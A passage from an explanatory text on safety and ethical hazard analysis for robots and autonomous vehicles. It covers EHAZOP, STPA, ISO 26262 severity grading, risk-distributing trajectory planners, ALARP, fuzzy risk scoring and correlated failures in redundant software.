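- suggesting stretching exercises when the user has not moved for a while.

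The groups identified three hazards that are not in BS 8611. One was users losing confidence in their own feelings. Another was "lack of associative control", in which users come to associate seeing other people with fixing something wrong, because the robot offers company as a remedy. The third was "cultural flattening". A user from a culture that values stillness might take the robot's prompts to move as showing how people ought to live, and gradually lose touch with their own customs. These hazards are plausible, but the workshops did not follow users over time to see whether they occur.

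Of the pupils who answered the relevant question, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. The workshop had 13 pupils, so that is at most nine people. It is also hard for them to know what they would have thought of otherwise. A better test would give a similar group the same robot and the same time, but no guide words. One hazard the pupils said they would have missed was lack of privacy, which they could have found in the BS 8611 list.

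The adult workshop is even weaker evidence. The 2024 study describes a session with the same robot, house, functions and number of participants, and all five participants were the study's authors. If this was the same session, much of the evidence for the method came from its inventors.

Menon and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for statistically significant results, and that the groups had time for only some of the guide words and functions. They studied only assistive robots in simple scenarios, and expect more difficulty with industrial robots that few people outside the factory understand. They also have not yet tested the whole process in sequence, from writing the plain-language description to finding the hazards. The workshops show that EHAZOP can prompt a good discussion among novices, but they do not show that it finds more hazards than an ordinary conversation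 would.

### The four steps of STPA

EHAZOP can identify that a user may feel abandoned, but it doesn't explain what would lead the robot to abandon them. **STPA**, or systems-theoretic process analysis, treats accidents as failures of control and traces a harm back to its possible causes. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps.

Stakeholders say what they value, and the analysts turn each value into a loss to prevent, such as loss of life. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the first list to about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later. Finally, the analysts reverse each hazard to get a constraint, so "aircraft come too close to each other" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".

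The analyst first draws the **control structure**, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. It includes people and organisations as well as machines, and showing a command does not imply that it will be obeyed. Drawing the diagram can reveal gaps before the analysis proper begins. For example, if pilots are responsible for switching off a faulty brake computer, they need some way to know that it is faulty. If the diagram has no such feedback, the pilots cannot do what the design requires of them.

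To find unsafe control actions, the analysts ask how each command could cause a hazard. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways. The controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give a potentially safe one too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

The analyst then writes **loss scenarios**, which explain why a controller might act unsafely. Common reasons include missing feedback and a wrong "process model", which is the controller's internal picture of the situation. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, analyses a spacecraft accident much like the Mars Polar Lander's. The computer disabled the thrusters in mid-air because its process model wrongly showed the craft on the ground. One resulting requirement is that the software must ignore the leg sensors until the legs have finished unfolding.

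The same reasoning applies to the Waymo car that passed a school bus on 12 January. Its process model was wrong because a remote assistant had given it wrong feedback. An analysis of the car alone would leave out the remote assistant.

### Counting social and ethical losses

Most guidance on STPA concerns systems such as aircraft and nuclear power plants, where people largely agree on what counts as a disaster. Leveson and Thomas define a loss broadly enough to also include harms that people dispute, and recent papers cover such harms. *E-LENS* (2025) gives loss of fairness as an example, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) includes discriminatory service and social polarisation.

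*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies hazard analysis to three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, software that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. It sorts the possible losses into safety-critical, performance-related and sociotechnical. These include the patient's life, comfort and autonomy for the insulin software, and creativity and diversity for the image generators.

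The four steps carried over, with few changes to the later steps, but Rismani and colleagues found that whether an action is unsafe often depends on its social setting. The sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software in effect controls the doctors and belongs above them in the diagram. That requirement makes a false alarm more dangerous, even though the software has not changed.

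The researchers also describe a hazard that testing the software alone would miss. The warning system could be acceptably accurate and still contribute to a baby's death if a doctor trusted it too much or misunderstood an alert. This supports including people in the analysis, but the evidence comes from three case studies that the researchers carried out themselves. Nobody has shown that hospitals using the method have fewer such accidents.

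### Both methods on the hospital robot

The table below applies both methods to the hypothetical hospital robot. For STPA, the losses are injury to the person on the floor, harm to the patient waiting for blood, and loss of anyone's dignity or privacy.

| The robot's task | EHAZOP question and hazard | STPA unsafe control action and possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Call staff to a person on the floor | NEVER: What if the robot does not call, though the person expects it to? They wait for help that nobody has sent. | The robot does not call when someone has collapsed, because its software mistakes a person under a blanket for a pile of laundry. |
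| Stay until help comes | LESS: What if it stays for less time than the person expects? They feel abandoned. | The robot leaves too soon, because the control room's computer acknowledges every call automatically and the planner treats this as a sign that help is coming. |
| Send images to the control room | MORE: What if more people see the images than the patient expects? Strangers see the patient half dressed. | The robot sends images for too long, because nothing tells it that a nurse has arrived. |
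| Deliver urgent blood | LATE: What if the blood arrives later than the surgeon expects? The surgeon stops trusting the robot and sends a porter every time. | The robot continues a delivery that the theatre has cancelled, because the cancellation went to the porters' desk, and a second patient waits for the robot. |

The EHAZOP column contains more about what people believe and feel. For example, the surgeon's loss of trust does not appear in the STPA column, because nobody listed it as a loss. The STPA column includes causes, so an engineer can turn it into requirements more easily. One such requirement would be that the robot may leave only after a member of staff, not a computer, confirms that someone is on the way.

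Leveson and Thomas criticise methods that look for departures from a specification, because the specification itself may be wrong. EHAZOP partly avoids this objection because it looks for departures from what users expect, and a robot can surprise people even when it follows its specification. But EHAZOP can miss hazards when the robot behaves as people expect. If patients have grown used to robots that film them, none of the eight guide words prompts a question about the filming. STPA would find this hazard if someone had listed privacy as a loss.

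EHAZOP also depends on who counts as a user. Menon and colleagues allow for several kinds of user, but the person on the floor did not choose to use the robot and may be unconscious. That person has no expectations for the group to compare with the robot's behaviour, so the group would have to ask what a reasonable person would expect in their place.

For MammoBot, Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD, a relative of HAZOP, to look for technical and procedural departures from the intended process, and STPA to look for unsafe actions arising from the interaction between people and the robot. Many of the hazards came from mistimed actions or from people misreading the system's state, rather than from broken parts. The resulting requirements made safety depend less on people getting the timing right.

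People who use structured methods also seem to want prompts. Participants who tried a related method in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) liked its clear steps but asked for checklists and examples to help them think of sources of bias. A hospital could sensibly start with an EHAZOP workshop, add what people fear to the list of losses, and then use STPA to find out how those losses could occur.

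### Is a structured search complete?

Numbered steps can give a team the impression that following them will uncover every ethical hazard. Menon and Rainer come close to claiming this when they call creativity and collaboration essential to ensuring that a team has addressed all the ethical hazards. Both may well be essential, but nothing in the workshops suggests that they are enough. Winfield and Winkle are more cautious about their own method, which they write is "not guaranteed to expose all ethical risks".

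In STPA, every later step depends on the list of losses made in the first. Leveson and Thomas write that management, government regulations or customers may define these losses. The person on the hospital floor is none of these. If the hospital's managers list injury, delay and cost, the analysts can follow the method perfectly and never consider humiliation. Rismani and colleagues accept that the analysts' values shape the result, but argue that a written list at least makes an omission visible, so others can challenge it. This helps, but only if someone who would notice the omission sees the list.

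*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) tries to add people who represent the public interest to the usual group of designers and managers. Because STPA is complicated, the researchers asked these participants to concentrate on the second step, mapping the system. This can reveal people and organisations that the designers forgot. However, a patient who joins at this step may be too late to influence what counts as a loss.

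One participant can change which hazards a group finds. In Pittsburgh, a pavement robot blocked a wheelchair user's ramp. An engineer who walks to work may think a robot waiting at the edge of the road looks cautious, but a wheelchair user would probably have asked where people were supposed to get off the road. EHAZOP could have recorded the problem under MORE (the robot takes up more of the ramp than people expect), and STPA could have recorded it as a loss of access. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a group with a wheelchair user but no blind person might have missed a different problem.

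Rismani and colleagues suggest having several different analysts work separately and comparing their lists. Biologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals live in an area, and it gives a rough idea of what is missing here too. If one team finds $n_1$ hazards, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose engineers find 12 hazards in the hospital robot, nurses and patients find 10, and six hazards are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the two groups have found 16 different hazards, so about four remain undiscovered.

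The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to be true, and the error usually makes the search look more complete than it is. A large overlap is reassuring only if the teams are different enough that they could have found different hazards. Suppose two teams of engineers from the same company each find 12 hazards, 11 of them the same. The formula gives an estimate of about 13 hazards in total, which is the number the teams have already found between them. But if nobody on either team has been a patient lying half dressed in a hospital corridor, both may have missed the same hazards.

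Any such analysis also goes out of date. Stefanakos and colleagues note that SHARD loses much of its value if the finished system differs significantly from the design it analysed. Rismani and colleagues add that retraining, software updates and new uses can outpace existing safeguards. Winfield and colleagues would repeat their assessment of Purrble if people other than children began to use it. Even an excellent analysis of Waymo's cars in July 2025 would have needed repeating in August, when a new software release changed how they behaved around school buses.

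## Judging how serious an ethical risk is

A design team has to estimate how serious each risk is to decide which hazards to tackle first and how much effort each deserves. The usual starting point is expected harm, $R = \sum_i p_i h_i$, which is the earlier expected-cost sum with the size of each harm, $h_i$, in place of its cost.

Suppose a team counts a bruise as 1 unit of harm and a broken hip as 100. A 1 in 100 chance of a bruise and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a broken hip each add 0.01 to the total, so on this measure they matter equally. The team can use tests and accident records to improve its estimate of the probability $p$, but the size of the harm $h$ is partly a value judgment, because no test will show that a broken hip is exactly as bad as 100 bruises.

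### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers seldom have good figures for either number, so they use grades. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, engineers grade each hazardous event on three scales. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes them:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
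- **Exposure** is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently).
- **Controllability** is whether an average driver could avoid the harm, from C0 (generally yes) to C3 (difficult or impossible).

The engineers add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives "automotive safety integrity level" (ASIL) D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. If the total is 6 or less, or any grade is zero, the event is rated "QM" (quality management), which means ordinary good engineering is enough. The level determines how strictly the engineers must work. For example, the target for random hardware failures that would defeat a safety goal is 10 per billion hours at level D and 100 at levels C and B.

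*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) applies this method to driverless delivery vans in a depot. Sensors around the site track vehicles and people, and a central computer sends each van its path ten times a second. The analysis lists eight hazards, all of which could end with a van hitting a pedestrian. One is that the emergency stop is unavailable when a critical fault occurs.

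The grade for this hazard depends on the van's speed and on who can walk near it. Where restrictions keep people out of the vans' area, the grade is QM below 10 miles per hour and A between 10 and 25. It rises to C between 10 and 25 miles per hour if people can walk anywhere.

The paper attributes the C rating to S3 severity, high exposure and low controllability, but does not list the three grades separately. Level C needs a total of 9, so exposure and controllability must add up to 6, either as E3 and C3 or as E4 and C2. Severity should stay at S3 when access is restricted, because a van at 25 miles per hour is just as dangerous to someone who enters the area anyway. To reach level A, which has a total of 7, the sum of the other two grades must fall from 6 to 4. If controllability is unchanged, the restrictions must lower exposure by two grades. Pandey and colleagues sensibly recommend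 starting with slow vans and restricted access.

The controllability scale is awkward to apply to autonomous machines. Because nobody is driving, Schildbach expects the rating generally to rise to C3, the least controllable class. But Pandey and colleagues rate the loss of a van's obstacle detector at level B at most, because the van's automatic emergency braking provides some control. That braking relies on a signal from the same detector, so it would not help if the detector failed. The grade therefore looks too low, and a low grade leads to weak safeguards, as it did with the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 Max.

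The paper also contains an arithmetic error. A van may keep driving for three seconds after losing contact with the central computer because, according to the paper, at 15 miles per hour it would travel 10 metres in that time, the range of its own sensors. It would actually travel about 20 metres.

Even when engineers grade risks carefully, ISO 26262 has two gaps for ethical harm. It counts only physical injury, so humiliating someone is rated S0, and a zero on any scale means QM however often the harm happens. It also lets engineers treat hazards one at a time. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the standard does not explicitly require anyone to calculate the whole vehicle's risk. UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding the risks up.

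### What a total leaves out

A total also does not show who bears the risk. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in three ways, and every collision would do the same harm to the person hurt. The figures are chances per million passes.

| Option | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Total | Highest individual risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

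A designer who minimises total risk picks A. One who protects the worst-off person picks B, because the highest individual risk is 3 instead of 4. One who wants equal risks would also accept B, but has no reason to prefer it to C. Equality is a poor guide on its own, because a designer who followed it would prefer C to A, although C is worse for both people.

The case for A is that it injures fewer people. Someone who spends half their time in cars and half on a bicycle would face an average risk of 2.5 under A and 3 under B, and should choose A. The argument weakens when people do not swap roles, because a cyclist who never rides in a self-driving car always faces a risk of 4 under A, while someone else faces a risk of 1.

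### A planner that combines the principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built software that weighs the total against its distribution. It repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates, for each path, the risk to every road user, as the probability of a collision times the harm it would do.
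2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if there is nothing better.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available level. Normally the cost combines risk, comfort and progress, but if no fully valid path exists, only risk counts.
4. It selects the path with the lowest cost, follows it for one time step and starts again.

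The model estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1 and is fitted to US crash records. The estimate depends on the speeds and masses involved and on the angle and place of impact. Mass matters a great deal. If a 1,600-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms including the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes about 94% of their combined change in velocity. By design, the model excludes age, gender and damage to property.

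The risk part of the cost is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R ,$$

where the $w$ terms are weights. $J_B$ is the average risk across road users, $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of them, and $J_M$ reflects the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. $J_R$ discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.

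Option A above has an average risk of 2.5 and a difference in risk of 3, while option B has an average of 3 and a difference of 0. If responsibility is left out, the planner would switch from A to B once $w_E$ exceeds one sixth of $w_B$. $J_M$ doesn't affect the choice, because it depends on the size of the harm and every collision in the example is equally harmful. This would surprise anyone who takes "priority for the worst-off" to mean priority for the person at greatest risk.

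The discount for responsibility is the most questionable part. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage pedestrians from stepping out just because they know the car will stop, and they never let the discount reach 100%. They also acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for their life. A child who runs into the road is another hard case, since a planner that ignores age cannot make allowances for children.

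The researchers ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights and compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the equally weighted planner put people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk than the selfish planner did, while the car's own risk was similar. In the simulated crashes, however, harm to people outside the car was similar under both planners, though there were few crashes to compare.

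The researchers left responsibility out of the test because the other road users in the simulation did not react to the car. The Technical University of Munich, where the team developed the software, announced plans to try it on the road with a research vehicle (TUM, 2023).

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) correct a simplification in earlier work by arguing that the same manoeuvre can carry different risks from different people's points of view. For example, an automated car may detect that it has enough room to pull in front of a slower car from its blind spot, but the slower car's driver does not know this. Their planner can minimise the automated car's own risk, everyone else's, or the average of the two.

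The tests covered 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average risk raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in considerable danger.

This is encouraging, but a 22% lower risk here does not mean 22% fewer injuries. The risk measure includes other people's uncertainty about what the car will do, which the researchers set by hand at three levels because good models of it do not yet exist. The simulated road users also did not react to the car.

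### As low as reasonably practicable

None of these planners determines how much risk is acceptable. In the UK, the law requires those responsible for a system to reduce its overall risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (**ALARP**). Roughly, they must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. They must therefore reduce even a small risk if doing so is cheap.

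Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, show that several designs can reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and still distribute it differently. If engineers make a car's object detector more sensitive, it misses fewer pedestrians but brakes more often for objects that are not there, which could cause a collision. The original and more sensitive settings might both be ALARP, but ALARP does not determine whether pedestrians or people in cars should bear more of the remaining risk.

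In their earlier paper, Menon and Alexander describe two ways to choose how much to reduce each risk. "Fairness in improvement" means trying to reduce every risk by a similar amount, and "fairness in outcome" means trying to bring every risk to a similar level. Suppose pedestrians face a risk of 8 in a million and passengers 4 in a million, and the team can remove a total of 4 in a million. The team would remove 2 from each under fairness in improvement, leaving pedestrians at 6 and passengers at 2. It would remove all 4 from the pedestrians' risk under fairness in outcome, leaving both groups at 4.

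Ethical risk is harder to judge when it falls on bystanders. A passenger has chosen the ride and benefits from it, but a pedestrian may have done neither. Menon and Alexander cite an estimate that introducing self-driving cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers would save 500,000 lives over 50 years, compared with waiting for a higher standard. This is a strong argument for early introduction, but the estimate does not show whose lives would be saved or whether some people would be in more danger than before. Menon and Alexander want developers to publish trade-offs, such as putting passengers before pedestrians, so that the people affected can give informed consent, but pedestrians who object would still have to cross roads used by these cars.

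Developers should estimate the risk to each group separately, and should not make any group worse off without a reason they would be willing to give that group in person. This is more workable than giving a veto to everyone exposed to a risk, which would rule out all traffic. Menon and Alexander note that pedestrians were not asked to consent to human drivers either.

Robotaxi incidents in San Francisco show why the separate estimates matter. Koopman and Widen report that the city's fire department recorded 74 of them, 11 in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The Tenderloin is also one of the busiest areas for emergency calls, so the figure does not prove that the cars behaved worse there. But its residents bore much of the risk of delayed help, even if they never took a robotaxi.

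### Putting a price on running a red light

A designer can also build the value judgment into the machine. *Stop at red?* (Lopez-Miguel, 2023) proposes a model in which a car decides whether to stop at a red light or drive through to save time. The model uses a risk matrix from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. The matrix combines six bands of frequency with four of severity. An accident that kills one person is "unacceptable" if its frequency is above 1 in 1,000, but "tolerable" in the "remote" band, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

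In the model, shorter journeys are better, and a journey of $t$ minutes has a value of $1/t$. A crash carries a penalty that grows with a risk-aversion factor $M$. If the trip takes $T$ minutes without the stop, the light stays red for $r$ minutes, and driving through has a probability $P$ of causing a crash, the car stops when

$$M - \frac{1}{M} > \frac{r}{T(T+r)P} - \frac{1}{T} .$$

In Lopez-Miguel's example, a car on a 50-minute trip reaches a one-minute traffic light. To make the risk remote, he sets $P$ at 5 in a million, so $M$ must exceed 78.4. With $M$ at that value, the car drives through the light only when the probability of a crash is below 5 in a million.

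The model usefully makes the designers' attitude to risk explicit, so other people can challenge it. But the same $M$ gives very different behaviour on different trips. On a ten-minute trip, with the same light and the same chance of a crash, $M$ would have to exceed about 1,800 for the car to stop. A car with $M$ set to 80 would stop on the long trip but run the light on the short one, because a minute's delay counts for more when the journey is short. The length of the trip is a strange reason to accept the same danger to other people.

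The penalty for injuries covers only car occupants, not pedestrians on the crossing. Lopez-Miguel used no real data, and he acknowledges another serious problem. Traffic lights work because most drivers obey them, so if every car made this calculation, crossing on green would become more dangerous, and cars might end up running red lights and stopping at green ones. A rule can therefore be worth obeying even when breaking it once looks safe.

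### Fuzzy scores

Many ethical risks do not have sharp boundaries. A patient with a severity score of 7 is barely sicker than one with a score of 6.9. Fuzzy logic deals with this by letting something belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1, so an illness might count as "medium" to degree 0.4 and "high" to degree 0.6. These degrees measure how well a word fits, rather than the probability of an event.

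*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) applies fuzzy logic to a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses medicine. The robot scores the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10. The software converts these scores into degrees of membership in fuzzy categories, applies rules written by experts, and combines the results into a risk between 0% and 100%. The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high.

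Each rule also has a certainty factor, which measures how confident the experts are in it. For example, one rule with a certainty factor of 0.9 rates the risk as high when severity is high and mental condition is bad. If "high severity" fits a case to degree 0.9 and "bad mental condition" fits to degree 0.8, the software multiplies the lower degree by the certainty factor, so the risk is "high" to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

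A set of rules can be consistent and still give answers that experts reject. Dyoub and Lisi's first set passed a check for gaps, contradictions, loops and duplicates. But when they compared it with a reference model they had discussed with medical experts, they found that it left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. They added these and ran two numerical checks, each requiring a result above 0.7. The rules passed one with 0.72 and failed the other with 0.64.

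A more basic problem is that the score covers only physical harm. It leaves out the patient's autonomy, which is half of the dilemma, so pressing a competent adult who has already said no does not raise the score. Dyoub and Lisi had implemented only the module that calculates risk, not the part that chooses what to do. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) describes most work in the field as conceptual or limited to evaluating risk, with no fully implemented and validated system for making the decisions.

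### Can dignity share a scale with injury?

All these methods turn harm into a number or a grade. This is crude but possible for injuries. Critics object that dignity and honesty are different, because nobody can say how many bruises are as bad as one deception. Some would add that even trying to make such a comparison is disrespectful, since it implies that enough convenience for the hospital could justify humiliating a patient.

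Attempts to rate harms on a common scale tend to measure harm to dignity by the injury it causes. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives an example in which biased output from a language model is a "critical" hazard, a grade that covers discriminatory harm that may cause physical or mental injury to several people. Unfair treatment that injures no one would be harder to grade. Even among injuries, Geisslinger and colleagues decline to say whether death is worse than lifelong disability.

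Designers set prices on harms, whether they admit it or not. If a hospital refuses to spend £500 to prevent ten humiliations a year, it has put some limit on what it will pay to avoid them. Defenders of a common scale can point to this, but it does not show that there is a correct price, or even a consistent one. The same hospital might spend £5,000 on the same problem after a complaint appears in a newspaper.

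Ranking harms avoids having to decide how much of one harm outweighs another. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order. A designer could rank kinds of harm in the same way, minimising injury first and using dignity to choose among options with equal injury risk. But options rarely have exactly equal risk, so dignity would seldom affect the choice. For example, the robot would film every patient all day if this reduced the chance of an injury by one in a billion.

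Hard limits protect dignity better. For example, the designers could forbid the robot from sending images anywhere except the control room, and then minimise injuries within that limit. No gain in speed or safety would justify an exception. But hard limits can conflict with each other, as the hospital's rules about a fallen person and urgent blood did. Some also still need a numerical threshold. Any robot that talks has some chance of misleading a patient, so a ban on deception has to specify how high a chance is acceptable.

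Hard limits work best for harms that designers can rule out completely, such as sending an image to the wrong place. When designers can only make a harm rarer, they still have to judge how rare is enough.

### Scoring two hazards of the hospital robot

Two hazards from the earlier analysis of the hospital robot show how this works. In one, the robot mistakes a collapsed person under a blanket for laundry and doesn't call for help. In the other, it keeps sending images of a half-dressed patient after a nurse has arrived. All the figures here are invented.

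Suppose the robot comes across someone on the floor ten times a year. It fails to recognise the person in 1 case in 50, and in a quarter of those failures nobody else finds them in time to prevent serious harm. The expected number of serious harms is 10 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. If the error rate were 1 in 10, the expected number would be one every four years, so the hospital should test the robot with people under blankets before relying on the estimate. Suppose also that the robot sends images for too long in eight of the ten cases.

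| | No call for help | Images sent for too long |
|---|---|---|
| Expected frequency | 0.05 serious harms a year | 8 times a year |
| Grades borrowed from ISO 26262 | S3 + E2 + C3 = 8 | S0 |
| Resulting level | B | QM |
| Loss of dignity, as patients might grade it | Moderate | High |
| Who bears the risk | The person on the floor | The person on the floor |

The missed call gets C3 because an unconscious person can do nothing about it. The images wrong someone 160 times as often but get QM because the borrowed scale doesn't account for dignity. The hospital should therefore keep the patients' grades in a separate row and not add them to the others.

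It should still deal with both hazards. A timer that cuts off the images after one minute, unless staff ask for more, would cost almost nothing, so under a rule like ALARP the low score doesn't justify leaving it out. The missed call needs more work. A sharper camera might recognise more people but would also show more of their bodies to the control room. A heat-sensing camera would reveal less, though a thick blanket could hide a person from both cameras at once.

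## When redundancy helps and when it fails

The hospital robot's estimated rate of one serious harm every 20 years applies if only its planner can recognise a person on the floor. Having a second component check too is an obvious improvement. How much it helps depends on how often the second component fails, and especially on whether it fails in the same situations as the planner.

### Replication, diversity and defence in depth

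**Replication** means installing identical copies. If the robot's computer burns out, a spare can take over. This works well against wear and random breakdowns, but all copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so they all give the same wrong answer to the same input.

**Diversity** means building the redundant parts differently, such as using a camera and a laser sensor to measure the same distance. In **N-version programming**, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the machine acts on the majority answer.

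**Defence in depth** means adding layers that do different jobs, so that a later layer can limit the harm when an earlier one fails. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives the example of a nuclear plant, which has shutdown rods, borated water and a concrete containment building. The hospital robot could have a checker, a low top speed and a soft bumper, which still works when the software has mistaken a person for laundry.

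Two diverse channels can reveal an error without showing which channel made it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe a self-driving golf cart that measures distance with both a stereo camera and LIDAR, which uses reflected laser light. When the two disagreed, there was no majority, so the team chose to trust the LIDAR more and use the camera as a check on it.

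### The argument for redundancy

The case for adding barriers rests on three premises:

1. Each barrier fails rarely.
2. Harm occurs only if all the barriers fail.
3. The failures are independent, so one barrier's failure does not make another's more likely.

If all three are true, the failure probabilities multiply. Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together once in a million. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of them add no protection.

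Multiplication is also attractive because it requires less testing. A team would need millions of trials to observe a one-in-a-million failure, but a few thousand trials of each barrier can show roughly how often it fails alone. This works only if the third premise holds, and testing each barrier separately does not check that premise.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers often correct for shared causes with the **beta-factor model**. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from a cause that also disables the other component. If each component fails with probability $p$, then

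$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 .$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 demands, 100 times as often as it would if the components failed independently. Halving $\beta$ would nearly halve the risk, but adding a third component exposed to the same cause would barely help, because the first term would stay the same.

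A value of 0.1 (10%) is realistic for industrial equipment. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggested values of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and similar equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's own handbook. The ranges in the international standard IEC 61508 are also lower than the review's, at 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment, according to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*.

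Hauge and colleagues found that some installations had no common-cause failures in certain groups of equipment, while others had a great many. An average is therefore a poor guide to any one site, and an even poorer guide to a robot's decision software, which fails because of its design rather than corrosion or bad maintenance.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

The beta-factor model measures how often components fail together but doesn't explain why. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave an explanation for software failures in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the programmers who might write a program to a given specification. For each input $x$, $\theta(x)$ is the proportion of them whose program would fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is.

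Now pick two of these programmers at random. Both of their programs fail on input $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs that arise in use gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta) .$$

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second term, the variance in difficulty, adds to that probability unless every input is equally difficult. Programs therefore tend to fail together even when the programmers work in complete isolation.

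Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each hard input causes 10% of programs to fail, and the other inputs cause no failures. An average program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Two programs fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. This matches the beta-factor example because if the first program has failed, the input must be hard, so the second program has a 10% chance of failing too.

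A majority vote among three programs would fail on 2.8% of the hard inputs, compared with 10% for a single program. But voting makes failure more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. If an input defeats 60% of programs, the vote fails 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for a single program.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Bishop explains that Littlewood and Miller later dropped this assumption. If programs built by two different methods tend to fail on different inputs, they could fail together even less often than independence predicts. Bishop describes pairs of faults in reactor-protection programs that behaved this way. In each pair, one program's errors were always 1s and the other's were always 0s, so the two could never both be wrong about the same value.

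Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same mathematics to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. If $b(x)$ is the chance that the builder makes a certain kind of error in situation $x$, and $t(x)$ is the chance that the checker misses it, the probability that an error gets through is

$$P_{\text{escape}} = E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t) .$$

Ghanem argues that shared training data makes the covariance larger, because a model is unlikely to flag the kinds of error it tends to make. The formula also applies to a robot's planner and checker, whether or not they use AI models.

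### Twenty-seven programs and an interceptor

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification and were told not to discuss their work. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on the same million random inputs, and the researchers compared its results with a reference program's.

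Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. That value implies that independent programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, about a tenth of the actual number.

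Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one program tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, although an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Students at both universities made the same errors, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

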